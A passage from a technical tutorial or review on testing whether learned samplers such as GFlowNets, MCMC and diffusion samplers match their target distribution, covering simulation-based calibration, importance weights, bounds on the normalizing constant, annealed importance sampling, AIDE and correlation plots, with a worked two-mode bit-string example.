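If the sampler is correct, every rank has probability 1/(M + 1). This is because x* and the sampler's M draws are all independent draws from the same posterior given y. Swapping x* with any of the other draws leaves the probabilities unchanged, so f(x*) is equally likely to be the lowest value, the second lowest and so on. This is true for each y, so it is also true averaged over datasets. It holds for any posterior and any f, as long as no two of the M + 1 values of f are equal.

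The shape of an uneven histogram helps identify the fault. If the sampler's values are too low, most of them lie below the true value and the ranks pile up at the high end. If the sampler is overconfident, its draws are too close together and the true value often falls outside their range, which produces a ∪ shape. An underconfident sampler spreads its draws too widely, so the true value lands in the middle too often, which produces a ∩ shape. Correlated draws also cause peaks at both ends, so people testing MCMC keep only some of the draws, such as every tenth or hundredth, depending on the effective sample size (ESS). Draws from a GFlowNet are independent, so they don't need this thinning.

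Talts and colleagues applied SBC to the eight-schools model. R-hat did not reveal a problem with this model in the experiment by Vehtari and colleagues, but the SBC histogram, from 10,000 simulated datasets with 100 draws each, clearly showed that the chains were biased. SBC can find a fault that all the chains share, because x* doesn't come from any of them.

### The two modes as a posterior

The target of the worked example is the posterior for one dataset in a simple Bayesian problem. A fair coin picks one of the two modes, and we draw a 30-bit string x from that mode. We then observe a label y, "first" or "second", which matches the mode with probability 2/3. If the label is "first", the posterior is our target, a mixture of the modes with weights 2/3 and 1/3. Sampler B draws from an equal mixture of the modes, which is the prior, so it ignores the data. We assume that sampler C, which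 lost the second mode of the original target, always draws from the mode given by the label.

Let f be 0 for strings with up to 15 ones and 1 for the rest. Most comparisons are then ties, and counting only the lower draws would make a correct sampler fail the check. Whenever x* is in the first mode, no draw can have a lower f, so about half of all ranks would be zero. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023) break ties at random. If E draws tie with x*, they add a random whole number from 0 to E to the count. This puts the tied objects in random order, so x* is again equally likely to take any position.

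Suppose a sampler picks the first mode with probability a when the label is "first" and with probability b when it is "second". With one draw per dataset (M = 1), the rank is 0 if x* is lower than the draw, or in half of all ties. The probability of rank 0 is

- (2/3)·(1 − a/2) + (1/3)·(1 − a)/2 = 5/6 − a/2 when the label is "first";
- (1/3)·(1 − b/2) + (2/3)·(1 − b)/2 = 2/3 − b/2 when the label is "second".

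Both labels are equally common, so the average is 1/2 whenever a + b = 1. The correct sampler (2/3 and 1/3), B (1/2 and 1/2) and C (1 and 0) therefore all pass. With two draws per dataset, uniform ranks also require 6a² − 7a + 2 = 0, whose only solutions are a = 2/3 and a = 1/2, so C fails but B still passes. Modrák and colleagues analyze a two-valued parameter with the same odds and likewise find that only the correct posterior and the prior pass.

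The condition a + b = 1 means that the sampler's draws, averaged over all datasets, match the prior. C satisfies this condition but fails SBC, so the two are not equivalent. Modrák and colleagues show that it is a mistake to describe SBC as a check of exactly this condition, as several papers do.

### Catching a sampler that ignores the data

B passes because x* and all of B's samples were drawn independently from the prior. No test quantity that depends on x alone can distinguish x* from those samples, however many datasets the tester simulates. Many researchers took this to be an inherent limit of SBC.

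Modrák and colleagues removed the limit by letting f also depend on the data. They mainly recommend using the joint likelihood, p(y|x) for the whole dataset. In the worked example, this likelihood is 2/3 if the string's mode agrees with the label and 1/3 if it doesn't. The true string agrees two times in three, but B's strings agree only half the time, so the true string ranks too high. The table gives the share of datasets at each rank, with nine draws per dataset.

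| | Rank 0 | Ranks 1–4 | Ranks 5–8 | Rank 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sampler, either test quantity | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| B, ranked by mode | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| B, ranked by likelihood | 7% | 31% | 49% | 13% |
| C, ranked by mode | 23% | 27% | 27% | 23% |
| C, ranked by likelihood | 40% | 27% | 27% | 7% |

About 140 datasets are enough to put B's excess of high ranks three standard errors from zero. C is easier to detect, since a few dozen datasets would show far too many ranks of zero. Detecting either problem with the KSD would have taken about 10^14 draws.

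Modrák and colleagues proved that a sampler with an incorrect distribution of f can pass only if its errors cancel when averaged over datasets. This happens with B when we rank by mode. The true string ranks too low against B's draws when the label is "first" and too high by the same amount when the label is "second". A test quantity that depends on y can reverse the order for some datasets so that the errors add up instead.

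They also proved that the ratio of the correct posterior probability to the sampler's, π(x)/q(x), is a test quantity that detects every possible fault, given enough simulations. They call it impractical because it requires the correct posterior. However, ranks only compare values for the same dataset, and Z is constant within a dataset. The importance weight R(x)/q(x) therefore gives the same ranks, and a tester can calculate it for any sampler with known q(x). For B, q is the prior, so R/q is the likelihood, which is why the likelihood detects samplers that return the prior so well. If q(x) is hard to calculate, the likelihood remains a good substitute.

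In their experiments, the unknowns were the two means of a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, and each dataset had three observations. When the sampler returned the prior, the ranks of the means showed no problem, but the likelihood showed large discrepancies after a handful of datasets. When the sampler ignored one of the three observations, the fault took about 20 datasets to detect. When it ignored one of 20 observations, the joint likelihood showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 datasets, but the likelihood of the missing observation alone revealed the fault fairly quickly. The joint likelihood was also the first to show that a sampler had the right distribution for each mean but no correlation between them.

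The joint likelihood isn't always the best quantity to test. A user of the statistical software Stan proposed a way to sample ordered proportions that add up to one, but an exponent in one of its formulas was off by one. Testing the joint likelihood was slow to reveal the error, while testing the prior density or the smallest proportion revealed it quickly. Modrák and colleagues recommend testing the individual parameters, the joint likelihood and a few quantities that matter for the application. Each additional quantity increases the chance of a false alarm, or reduces power if the tester corrects for this. Modrák and colleagues could construct faulty samplers that passed several tests, but they found few that a programmer might plausibly write by accident.

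### Good on average, wrong on the real data

Uniform ranks describe a sampler's behavior across datasets simulated from the prior, but a user usually has one real dataset. Suppose a sampler is correct for 99% of simulated datasets and badly wrong for the other 1%, for which the true value always gets rank 0. With nine draws per dataset, rank 0 then occurs 10.9% of the time instead of 10%, and detecting that difference at three standard errors takes about 10,000 datasets. The sampler is useless to a user whose real dataset falls in the 1%.

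Talts and colleagues found a mild form of this when they tested INLA, a fast approximation to the posterior, on 1,000 datasets simulated from a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya. The rank histogram looked uniform, but a cumulative plot showed slightly too many low ranks. The researchers attribute the error to surveys with almost no positive cases. They consider the approximation good for Kenya, where prevalence was around 5.4%, but inappropriate for a country where it is 0.1%.

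Posterior SBC focuses the test on the real data. The tester draws x′ from the sampler's posterior for the real data, simulates a second dataset from x′, and runs the sampler again on both datasets together. The first posterior acts as the prior for the second dataset, so the rank of x′ should again be uniform. But x′ now comes from the sampler being tested, which weakens the test. If the sampler misses a mode of the real posterior, x′ never comes from that mode, and the ranks can still be uniform if the second run misses it too.

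King (2026), in *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods*, applied the method to software that dates the branches of evolutionary trees. The software passed on both Indo-European vocabulary and horsefly RNA, with 100 simulated datasets for each. But in the language analysis, adding the second, simulated dataset hardly changed the estimates. The software put the root of the tree at about 8,000 years in every run, although the roots of the trees used to simulate the data ranged from 6,000 to 13,000 years. King attributes this to a theoretical limit on how precisely such data can determine dates, and got the same result after replacing the real data with simulated data. Software that ignored the second dataset would also have produced uniform ranks for the dates, for the same reason that B passes, so the pass is weak evidence that the software handles the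 dates correctly.

### Evolutionary trees and causal graphs

Developers of evolutionary software commonly test coverage, a coarser form of the rank test. In *How to Validate a Bayesian Evolutionary Model*, Mendes, Bouckaert and colleagues (2024) simulate 100 datasets, calculate a 95% interval for each parameter, and accept the software if between 90 and 99 of the intervals contain the true value. This test is lenient, because software whose intervals really had 90% coverage would still pass 58% of the time. Mendes and colleagues also warn against simulating with the software under test, because the check can become circular. King did this for the prior trees, which came from running the MCMC software without data.

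As with R-hat, the tester first has to turn each tree into a number. The traditional method ranks branching patterns by how often they appear in the MCMC sample, so it can't rank the true tree if the sample doesn't contain it. In *Bayesian Credible Sets for Phylogenetic Tree Topologies with Applications to Coverage Analysis*, Klawitter and Drummond (2025) found that, with 10,000 sampled trees per dataset, this method could rank the true tree in only about 10% of simulations with 40 or 50 species, and in none with 80 or more.

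They instead fitted a conditional clade distribution to the sampled trees. A clade is a group of all the descendants of one ancestor. The model starts with the full set of species and repeatedly splits each group in two, with probabilities estimated from the sample. A tree's probability is the product of its split probabilities, so the model is in effect a learned sampler with known q(x). It can score and generate trees that the sample doesn't contain.

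Klawitter and Drummond used q(x) itself as the test quantity. In 250 simulations for each of six settings with 40 to 200 species, they drew 10,000 trees from the fitted model and ranked the true tree's probability among theirs. The simplest version of the model, which uses only how often each clade appears, failed in all six settings. A version that uses the frequencies of splits mostly stayed within the expected range in three of the smaller settings and missed slightly in the larger ones. Klawitter and Drummond suspect that 10,000 trees were too few to fit this version, but correlation between the MCMC draws may also have contributed. SBC can't separate these causes because it tests the whole chain of steps from the data to the final draws.

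A tester can also check whether a tree contains a particular clade, with f equal to 1 if it does and 0 if not. Random tie-breaking makes this valid, but if the clade is rare, x* and all the draws usually lack it, and the rank is pure noise. It is better to pick, for each dataset, a clade that appears in about half of a separate batch of the sampler's draws. The test stays valid because the choice doesn't involve x* or the draws that the tester ranks.

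The same approach works for causal graphs, which use arrows to show which variables influence which others. The tester draws a graph and its arrow strengths from the prior, simulates measurements, and gives only the measurements to the sampler. The natural test quantity is the presence of a particular arrow, because the joint likelihood can miss errors in an arrow's direction. In many models, "A influences B" and "B influences A" fit observational data equally well, so two graphs that differ only in that direction have the same likelihood once the arrow strengths are averaged out. Suppose the prior also gives both directions equal probability, but the sampler always returns "A influences B". Ranking by likelihood gives only ties, and the sampler passes. If f is instead the presence of the arrow from A to B, the true graph lacks it half the time while all nine draws have it, so 55% of the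 ranks are zero, compared with 10% for a correct sampler.

### Correcting a miscalibrated sampler

A tester who has measured a sampler's miscalibration can try to correct it. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) do this for one numerical parameter at a time in *Approximate posterior recalibration*. For each simulated dataset, they calculate a z-score, which is the true value minus the sampler's mean, divided by the sampler's standard deviation. Over many datasets, the z-scores should have a standard deviation of 1. If it is 2.5, they stretch the sampler's draws for the real data around their mean by a factor of 2.5. In a second version, they search for the factor that gives an interval the right coverage.

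In a test with a normal distribution, they made the posterior three times too narrow, and the z-scores gave a correction factor of 3.08. They then tried a fast approximation called ADVI on the average effect in the eight-schools model. The correction factor was 2.48, after which the 95% intervals contained the true value in 95.8% of simulations and the 50% intervals in 50.5%. A factor of about 2 would have matched the width of the correct posterior, but the intervals had to be wider because ADVI also misplaced the center, by an amount that varied between datasets. The corrected intervals have the right coverage on average, but for any one dataset they are still off-center and too wide.

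Cai and colleagues also examined simulating from the posterior for the real data but leaving those data out of the later fits. This distorts the results of even an exact method. If the prior and the measurement error are both standard normal, the correct posterior for a measurement y has mean y/2 and standard deviation 0.71. Data simulated from it center on y/2, and the prior pulls the new estimates halfway to zero again, to about y/4. The true values used in the simulation therefore tend to lie farther from zero than the estimates. Correcting for this difference changes the posterior mean to 3y/4 and its standard deviation to 0.61. Posterior SBC avoids the problem by including the real data in the later fits too.

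A tester can't stretch a set of trees or strings, but could recalibrate the probability of a yes-or-no property. Sampler C assigns 100% probability to the string belonging to the mode named by the label, and simulations would show that this is true only two times in three. Replacing 100% with 67% corrects the mode's probability, but C's draws still all come from one mode. Sampler B always gives each mode 50%, and over all datasets each mode is correct half the time. B is therefore already calibrated, and recalibration would leave it unchanged even though its probabilities don't help identify the correct mode.

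### Cost, and targets without data

The computing time SBC needs depends mainly on whether the sampler must be retrained for each dataset. An amortized sampler is a network that takes y as an input and is trained once for all datasets. Testing it on 200 datasets with 99 draws each takes 19,800 draws, or about 20 seconds at a thousand draws per second. If the sampler must instead be trained from scratch on each dataset, and each training run takes an hour, the same test takes 200 hours of computing. The runs can be done in parallel, and Talts and colleagues point out that even a few simulations can catch gross errors.

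For an amortized sampler, SBC tests the network that will process the real data, though only on data like those the prior generates. With retraining, it tests 200 other networks, so a pass is evidence that the training procedure usually works, but the run on the real data could still go wrong.

SBC requires a model that generates data, and many learned samplers have none. For example, when the score is a molecule's predicted binding strength, no true molecule is drawn from a prior and no measurements are generated from it. There is only one target distribution, and no exact draw from it to rank among the sampler's draws.

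A tester could invent a data-generating process by drawing an object x uniformly, keeping it with probability R(x)/R_max, where R_max is the highest possible reward, and treating "kept" as the data. The posterior given "kept" is then exactly the target. But this is rejection sampling, which is impractical when high rewards are rare. In the worked example, it would keep one string in 41 million. Raising the reward to a high power, as GFlowNet developers often do, makes kept objects even rarer.

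## Importance weights and bounds on the normalizing constant

For targets without simulated data, the tester can also compare the sampler's probability q(x) for each drawn object with that object's score R(x), provided q(x) can be calculated. This takes one evaluation of R per draw and also produces an estimate of Z, the normalizing constant that the earlier tests had to avoid using.

### A ratio that should be the same for every object

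The importance weight of an object is w(x) = R(x)/q(x). As the first section noted, a correct sampler gives every object the same weight, Z. Conversely, if every object has the same weight c, then R(x) = c·q(x). Summing over all objects gives Z = c, because the probabilities q(x) sum to one. Therefore q(x) = R(x)/Z, and the sampler is correct.

Equal weights prove that the sampler matches the target only if they are equal for all objects, including those the sampler never produces. Sampler C's weight is 34.9 on practically every draw, which is two thirds of the true Z of 52.3, because the first mode holds two thirds of the probability. Sampler B's weight is 69.8 in the first mode and 34.9 in the second, so one draw from each mode is enough to prove that B is faulty.

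The average weight over the sampler's draws estimates Z:

the average of w(x) over draws from q = the sum of q(x)·R(x)/q(x) = Z.

This holds for any sampler that gives some probability to every object with a positive score, even if the fit is poor. For B the average is (69.8 + 34.9)/2 = 52.3, which is the true normalizing constant. Putting this value into the formula for total variation distance (TV) from the first section gives B's true error of 1/6. Weighting B's draws by w also restores the correct two-to-one odds between the modes.

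In theory, the average for C is also 52.3. But a third of it comes from strings near the second mode, which typically have weights of around 10^25 and which C almost never draws. Any sample of practical size therefore gives 34.9, a third too low, with almost no scatter to reveal the error.

The importance-weight version of the effective sample size (ESS) measures how unequal the weights are:

ESS = (the sum of the weights)² / (the sum of the squared weights).

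For n draws, the effective sample size equals n if all the weights are equal and is close to 1 if a single weight dominates. Testers usually report it as a fraction of n. For B this is 90%, so 1,000 weighted draws are about as informative as 900 exact ones. For C it is essentially 100%, but the fraction would be about 1.5·10^−28 if C's sample were large enough to include the second mode in its proper share.

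A published ESS may not describe the finished sampler. *Energy-based generator matching* (2025) reports the ESS fraction for a 10 × 10 Ising model, but the weights are from estimates that the method uses during training. A high value means those estimates are efficient, but the trained sampler could still miss a mode.

### A lower bound and an upper bound

Since R(x) = Z·π(x), the logarithm of a weight is log Z + log(π(x)/q(x)). Averaging it over two different sets of draws gives

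the average of log w over draws from the sampler = log Z − KL(q||π),

the average of log w over draws from the target = log Z + KL(π||q).

Neither KL divergence can be negative, so the first average is a lower bound on log Z and the second is an upper bound. These are the evidence lower bound (ELBO) and the evidence upper bound (EUBO), named after "evidence", a Bayesian term for Z. Subtracting the lower bound from the upper bound cancels log Z and leaves the sum of the two KL divergences, so a tester with exact draws from the target can measure the total error without knowing Z.

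| | Estimate of Z, own draws | ESS, own draws | Lower bound | Upper bound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sampler | 52.3 | 100% | 3.96 | 3.96 | 0 |
| Sampler B | 52.3 | 90% | 3.90 | 4.01 | 0.12 |
| Sampler C | 34.9 | 100% | 3.55 | 22.2 | 18.6 |

A tester who has only draws from C can't tell that 3.55 is too low. Exact draws from the target reveal the fault, because only two thirds of them have a log weight of 3.55, and the rest, from the second mode, have log weights of around 59. The probability that ten exact draws all miss the second mode is less than 2%.

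*Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) explains why upper bounds are harder to get than lower bounds. A lower bound only requires finding regions of high probability, while an upper bound requires evidence that no more probability lies elsewhere. An exact draw from the target provides some of that evidence.

Taking the logarithm after averaging the weights gives a tighter lower bound on log Z, 3.96 instead of 3.90 for B. Grosse and colleagues call such an estimate a stochastic lower bound: its mean is at most log Z, and it exceeds log Z by more than b nats with probability less than e^−b. An overestimate of more than 5 nats occurs less than 0.7% of the time. Underestimates have no such limit, as C shows. If two samplers of the same target give clearly different estimates of Z, the lower one is more likely to be wrong. A thousand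 draws from B estimate Z to within about 1%, enough to show that C's estimate of 34.9 is too low, even though B is also faulty.

Machine-learning researchers often report the held-out likelihood, which is the average of log q(x) over data that the model didn't see in training. If the data are exact draws from the target, the upper bound equals the average of log R minus the held-out likelihood. The average of log R is the same for every sampler, so the held-out likelihood ranks samplers in the same order as KL(π||q). But the tester can't calculate the size of that divergence without also knowing Z.

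### When many paths lead to an object

In many GFlowNets, q(x) is a sum over more trajectories than anyone could list. Zhang, Malkin and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Flow Networks for Discrete Probabilistic Modeling*, estimate it by working backwards. They take an object x, draw M trajectories from x back to the start with the backward policy P_B, and calculate

q(x) ≈ the average of P_F(τ)/P_B(τ|x),

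where P_F(τ) is the product of the forward probabilities along trajectory τ and P_B(τ|x) is the product of the backward ones. The expected value is exactly q(x), because the backward probability of each path cancels and leaves the sum of P_F(τ) over all paths to x. Zhang and colleagues used the estimator for the held-out likelihood of GFlowNets that fill in binary vectors, such as black-and-white images, in any order. In their method a second network learns the score from the same data, so this likelihood measures the fit to the data. A sampler could match its learned score perfectly and still do badly if the score itself were wrong.

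The estimator's variance depends on how closely P_B matches the sampler's distribution over paths to x. Each term equals q(x) times P_F(τ|x)/P_B(τ|x), where P_F(τ|x) is the probability that the sampler took path τ given that it ended at x. If the two probabilities agree on every path, one backward trajectory gives q(x) exactly. In general, the relative variance of a single term is the average of the squared ratio under P_B, minus one.

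Suppose a sampler switches bits on strictly from left to right, while the backward policy removes them in random order. A string with three ones has six possible orders, so a backward path gives an estimate of 6·q(x) with probability 1/6 and zero otherwise. A string with 27 ones has about 10^28 orders, so in practice every estimate is zero, even if the sampler is perfect. Milder mismatches also accumulate. If each step independently raises the average squared ratio by 5%, a 10% standard error requires about 330 backward paths for a 30-step object and 13,000 for a 100-step one.

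The logarithm of the estimate is too low on average, so the held-out likelihood comes out too low as well, and the upper bound on log Z remains valid but looser. For the lower bound, where x comes from the sampler, the tester must include the path that the sampler actually took among the M paths. Otherwise the estimates of q(x) will tend to be too low, the weights too high, and the supposed lower bound may exceed log Z. With M = 1, both bounds use the weight of a single path,

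w(τ) = R(x)·P_B(τ|x)/P_F(τ).

*Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* uses these path weights for diffusion samplers, which turn random noise into an object in many small steps.

Path weights measure the error over whole trajectories, which is at least as large as the error over finished objects (Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues, 2022, *GFlowNets and Variational Inference*). A wide gap between the bounds may therefore mean that the sampler produces the wrong objects, or only that it builds the right ones along paths that are unlikely under P_B.

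### The training loss and the weights

In terms of path weights, the trajectory balance loss from the first section is (log Z_θ − log w(τ))², where Z_θ is the learned constant. Averaged over the sampler's own trajectories, it becomes

the variance of log w(τ) + (log Z_θ − the average of log w(τ))².

The second term is zero when log Z_θ equals the average log weight, which is the lower bound. Training on the sampler's own draws therefore moves log Z_θ towards the lower bound rather than the true log Z, which is why C learned 34.9. The first term is the spread of the weights, which is zero for any sampler that reproduces one part of the target perfectly and never samples the rest.

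If B and C write their bits from left to right and each has its best value of Z_θ, B's loss is 0.12 and C's is about 2·10^−8. C's loss is about six million times lower, even though C is the worse sampler. Whitammer and colleagues proved that, on the sampler's own trajectories, the average gradient of the loss with respect to the forward policy is twice the gradient of the KL divergence from the forward trajectory distribution to the target's. Training on these trajectories therefore reduces the KL divergence in the direction that barely penalizes a lost mode.

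A network trained to evaluate the sampler has the same weakness. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* trains a second network to assign a value to each partly built object, and proves that the correct value at the start is log Z minus the KL divergence over trajectories. This network therefore also estimates the lower bound. It learns from the sampler's trajectories, so it can't reveal that C misses a second mode, because C's trajectories contain no evidence of one.

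The loss is much more informative on trajectories that the sampler didn't generate. A tester who knows a good object can follow P_B back from it and compute the loss along that path. For C and the string of thirty ones, the loss is about 4,700. Zhang and colleagues train partly on such backward trajectories from data because they visit regions that the forward policy may explore poorly. A high loss on one known object proves that the sampler is wrong, but the size of the error depends on the total probability of such objects, which a hand-picked example doesn't show.

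### Annealed importance sampling

A tester can also estimate Z without using the learned sampler. Weighting draws from some simple distribution rarely works, because they almost never land where the target has its probability. Annealed importance sampling (AIS) replaces the one large jump with many small ones. Grosse and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. Choose a starting distribution that is easy to sample exactly and has a score f₁ with a known normalizing constant Z₁. Define a series of scores f_t(x) = f₁(x)^(1−β_t)·R(x)^(β_t), with β_t rising from 0 to 1.
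2. Draw x from the starting distribution and set the weight to Z₁.
3. For each t, multiply the weight by f_t(x)/f_{t−1}(x), then move x by an MCMC step that leaves the distribution proportional to f_t unchanged.
4. Repeat the whole run many times and average the final weights.

The expected weight is exactly Z even if the Markov chains never converge, for the same reason as with GFlowNet paths. Each run is a trajectory, and running its steps in reverse defines a backward policy. Using more intermediate distributions makes the weights more equal and the estimate more accurate.

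In the worked example, a natural starting distribution is the uniform one, with Z₁ = 2^30. As β_t rises, the strings move towards one mode or the other, until the bit-flipping chains can no longer cross between them. When this happens, the first mode has only about 2^β_t times the probability of the second, so the chains split more evenly than two to one. The weights correct this because runs in the first mode gain more weight in the remaining steps. The resulting estimate is close to 52.3, which shows that C's estimate is too low. If the runs started from draws of C instead, they would all stay in the first mode and the estimate would again be 34.9.

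AIS takes far more computation than weighting a learned sampler's draws. A hundred runs with 10,000 intermediate distributions need about a million evaluations of R. If each evaluation takes one second, the runs would take nearly 12 days, while weighting 1,000 draws would take about 17 minutes.

### Bidirectional Monte Carlo

AIS can also miss a mode, and its estimate is only a stochastic lower bound. Grosse and colleagues obtain a stochastic upper bound by running AIS backwards. They start from one exact draw from the target, apply the MCMC steps in reverse order, and multiply the weight by f_{t−1}(x)/f_t(x) at each stage until they reach the starting distribution. The average weight estimates Z₁/Z. Dividing Z₁ by this average gives an estimate of Z whose logarithm has probability less than e^−b of falling more than b nats below log Z.

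They call the combination bidirectional Monte Carlo. Both bounds approach log Z as the number of intermediate distributions grows, so the tester can add more until the bounds nearly meet. Grosse and colleagues treat log Z as known once the bounds agree to within about 1 nat, which is accurate enough for comparing statistical models. Testing a sampler can require more precision. C's lower bound is only 0.41 nats below log Z, so an uncertainty of 1 nat could hide the fault.

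The exact draw usually comes from simulated data, as in simulation-based calibration. In the Bayesian version of the worked example, for a third of the simulated datasets, the true string lies in the mode that C never visits. C's log weight at the true string is then tens of nats too high, so a few dozen simulations are ample to detect the missed mode.

In *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016) use the difference between the bounds to test AIS as a sampler, treating the final state of each run as its draw. The expected difference is at least KL(q||π) + KL(π||q), where q is the distribution of these final states. It could be much larger because it also includes the mismatch between the forward and backward paths. They therefore calculate the expected difference and the KL sum exactly for three targets on a 7 × 7 grid, with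 MCMC steps to adjacent cells. The table shows the results in nats for 1,000 intermediate distributions.

| Target | True sum of the two KLs | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores with moderate differences | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| Random scores with large differences, forming separate modes | 1.84 | 2.31 |
| Four regions divided by a barrier, one with 87% of the probability | 1.09 | 1.18 |

The bound is over ten times too high in the easy case but still small enough to show that the sampler works. In the two hard cases, it is within 26% and 9% of the true value because most of the mismatch there is in the final states. These spaces are tiny, so the results are weak evidence about how tight the bound is for graphs or molecules.

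A real dataset comes with no exact draw, so Grosse and colleagues estimate the model's hyperparameters, such as the noise level, from the real data, simulate a new dataset with them, and calculate both bounds on the simulated data. They then run forward AIS on both datasets with increasing numbers of steps and check that the lower bounds level off at a similar rate. They made this comparison by eye and say they would prefer a stronger check. They also found a bug in WebPPL, a programming language for statistical models, using the method.

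### AIDE: comparing one sampler with another

Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka (2017), in *AIDE*, replace the exact target with a second, trusted sampler, which they call the gold standard. Their algorithm draws objects from both samplers, estimates both samplers' probabilities for every object, and adds two averages:

the average of log(q_gold/q_test) over draws from the gold standard, plus the average of log(q_test/q_gold) over draws from the sampler under test.

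If the probabilities are exact, AIDE estimates the sum of the two KL divergences between the samplers. If a sampler has hidden internal choices, AIDE estimates its probabilities by drawing choices that could have led to the object, as a GFlowNet's backward policy does. When the object came from that sampler, AIDE includes the choices the sampler actually made. The estimate is then, on average, an upper bound on the sum of the divergences, and Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka proved that using more sets of choices never loosens this bound.

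One of their experiments resembles the worked example. The target had two modes, and the method under test drew candidates from a simple distribution and picked one with probability proportional to its weight. When the simple distribution missed the left mode, the estimates of log Z suggested that the method had nearly converged, but AIDE detected the missing mode. In another experiment, on a clustering model, a method that sampled from the prior produced about the right average number of clusters, but AIDE clearly showed that the method was inaccurate.

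AIDE's result depends on the gold standard. A correct one would give 0.12 nats for B and 18.6 for C, but using a second copy of C would give C a perfect score. The gold standard can be imperfect as long as it covers the target. Even using B would show that C is inaccurate, with a result of about 28 nats. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka tested this on a model of a hidden sequence for which exact sampling is possible. Using a high-quality approximate sampler as the gold standard gave nearly the same results as using the exact one. They suggest checking a gold standard on simulated data first, then using it to measure how much accuracy a faster sampler loses.

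AIDE isn't yet practical for ordinary MCMC because it requires sampling a plausible history of the chain given only its final state. This is hard to do, and poor histories make the bound far too high.

### The bounds in benchmarks

*Beyond ELBOs* gives the most detailed comparison of these measures, testing a dozen methods on real-valued targets. One target was an equally weighted mixture of 40 normal distributions in 50 dimensions, for which log Z is 0. The last column below gives the Wasserstein distance to exact draws, which measures how far samples would have to move to match the target.

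| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single normal distribution | −3.7 | 164 | 39,360 |
| Adaptive mixture of normals | −1.7 | 240 | 32,005 |
| Diffusion sampler DDS | −13 | 292 | 5,551 |
| Diffusion sampler LDVI | −29 | 51 | 5,038 |
| Diffusion sampler MCD | −185 | 44 | 5,026 |
| Diffusion sampler DIS | −181 | 546 | 3,045 |

The first two methods lost most of the modes but have the best lower bounds. The single normal's −3.69 equals −log 40, the score of a perfect copy of one mode out of 40. The diffusion samplers avoided this collapse and have much worse lower bounds. The upper bound correctly ranks LDVI and MCD above both collapsed methods but ranks DDS and DIS below them, probably because diffusion samplers need path weights, which add slack that the simpler methods don't have. *Beyond ELBOs* therefore warns against using the upper bound to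 compare different kinds of sampler. Its published scores also average each run's best result for each measure, so the two bounds in one row of the table may come from different points in training.

In the same experiments, the ESS was often close to 0 or 1 on targets with several modes, which makes it a poor measure of how severe a collapse is. Both values can arise for Sampler C, whose ESS is 100% when estimated from its own draws and practically zero when estimated from exact draws.

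The later paper *Learning Boltzmann Generators via Constrained Mass Transport* similarly found the lower bound unreliable for comparing samplers of molecular shapes, and recommends the difference between the upper and lower bounds as a measure of fit. *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* (2025) reports both bounds for the same reason.

For discrete targets, *Discrete diffusion samplers and bridges* (2026) uses both bounds together with errors in the average spin and in the correlation between pairs of spins. Its target draws come from a long run of the Swendsen–Wang algorithm, an MCMC method that flips whole clusters of spins at once. The run had about 17 million steps, of which the researchers kept one in 1,024, or about 16,000 draws. An upper bound from such draws is only as trustworthy as the chain. If the chain had missed the same mode as the sampler, the two bounds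 could nearly agree at a value that was too low. (The section on language models reports similar bounds for text.)

### How the bounds loosen with dimension

Small errors in each part of an object add up in the bounds and multiply in the ESS. Suppose the target independently sets each bit to one with probability 1/11, and a sampler uses 0.0971 instead. Each bit adds 0.00023 nats to KL(q||π) and lowers the ESS by 0.044%.

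| Number of bits | log Z minus the lower bound | ESS |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.007 nats | 98.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.23 nats | 65% |
| 10,000 | 2.3 nats | 1.3% |

When q(x) is exact, as here, the wider gap reflects a real error, since the TV distance also rises, to about 0.7 for 10,000 bits. But the gap can keep growing after TV has nearly reached its maximum of 1, and the ESS soon becomes too small to estimate. For samplers that need path weights, every step also loosens the bound. In *Beyond ELBOs*, the lower bound for DDS was too low by 13 nats in 50 dimensions, 156 nats in 196 dimensions and 2,618 nats in 784 dimensions, although the three targets also differed in other ways.

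The 784-dimensional target was a model of small images of clothing. The single normal distribution produced images of only one class, while DDS produced several. Yet the normal distribution's lower bound was only 58 nats too low, and its upper bound was 939 nats too high, compared with 3,925 for DDS. Using more and smaller steps tightened the bounds for diffusion samplers but took more time and memory.

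## Comparing sampler and target on small sets of objects

The bounds on Z average over the sampler's own draws, which may miss a mode, or over exact draws from the target, which are rarely available. A tester can also pick a set of objects from any source, calculate R(x) and q(x) for each one, and check whether q(x) is proportional to R(x). As with importance weights, q(x) must be computed exactly or estimated along backward paths.

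### Plotting log-probability against log-reward

For a correct sampler, log q(x) = log R(x) − log Z. If we plot log q(x) against log R(x) for a reference set of objects, the points lie on a line with a slope of 1. Z only sets the height of the line, so we don't need to know it. Any vertical scatter around the line equals the scatter of the log importance weights, log R(x) − log q(x).

GFlowNet researchers usually reduce this plot to a single number. *Learning GFlowNets from partial episodes for improved convergence and stability* (2022) reports the Pearson correlation between the two logarithms on held-out molecules from a space of about 10^12 states. *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization* (2024) reports the same correlation for two sets of molecules and the Spearman rank correlation for bit strings. *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets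 via Markov Chain Perspectives* (2026) also reports the rank correlation, along with the number of modes.

Neither correlation measures the size of the error. The table shows what a tester would find in the worked example with a large reference set.

| Sampler | Reference set | TV | Slope | Correlation of logs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | any | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| q proportional to R² | any | 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
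| Sampler B | target draws | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.99 |
| Sampler C | target draws | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Sampler C | its own draws | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

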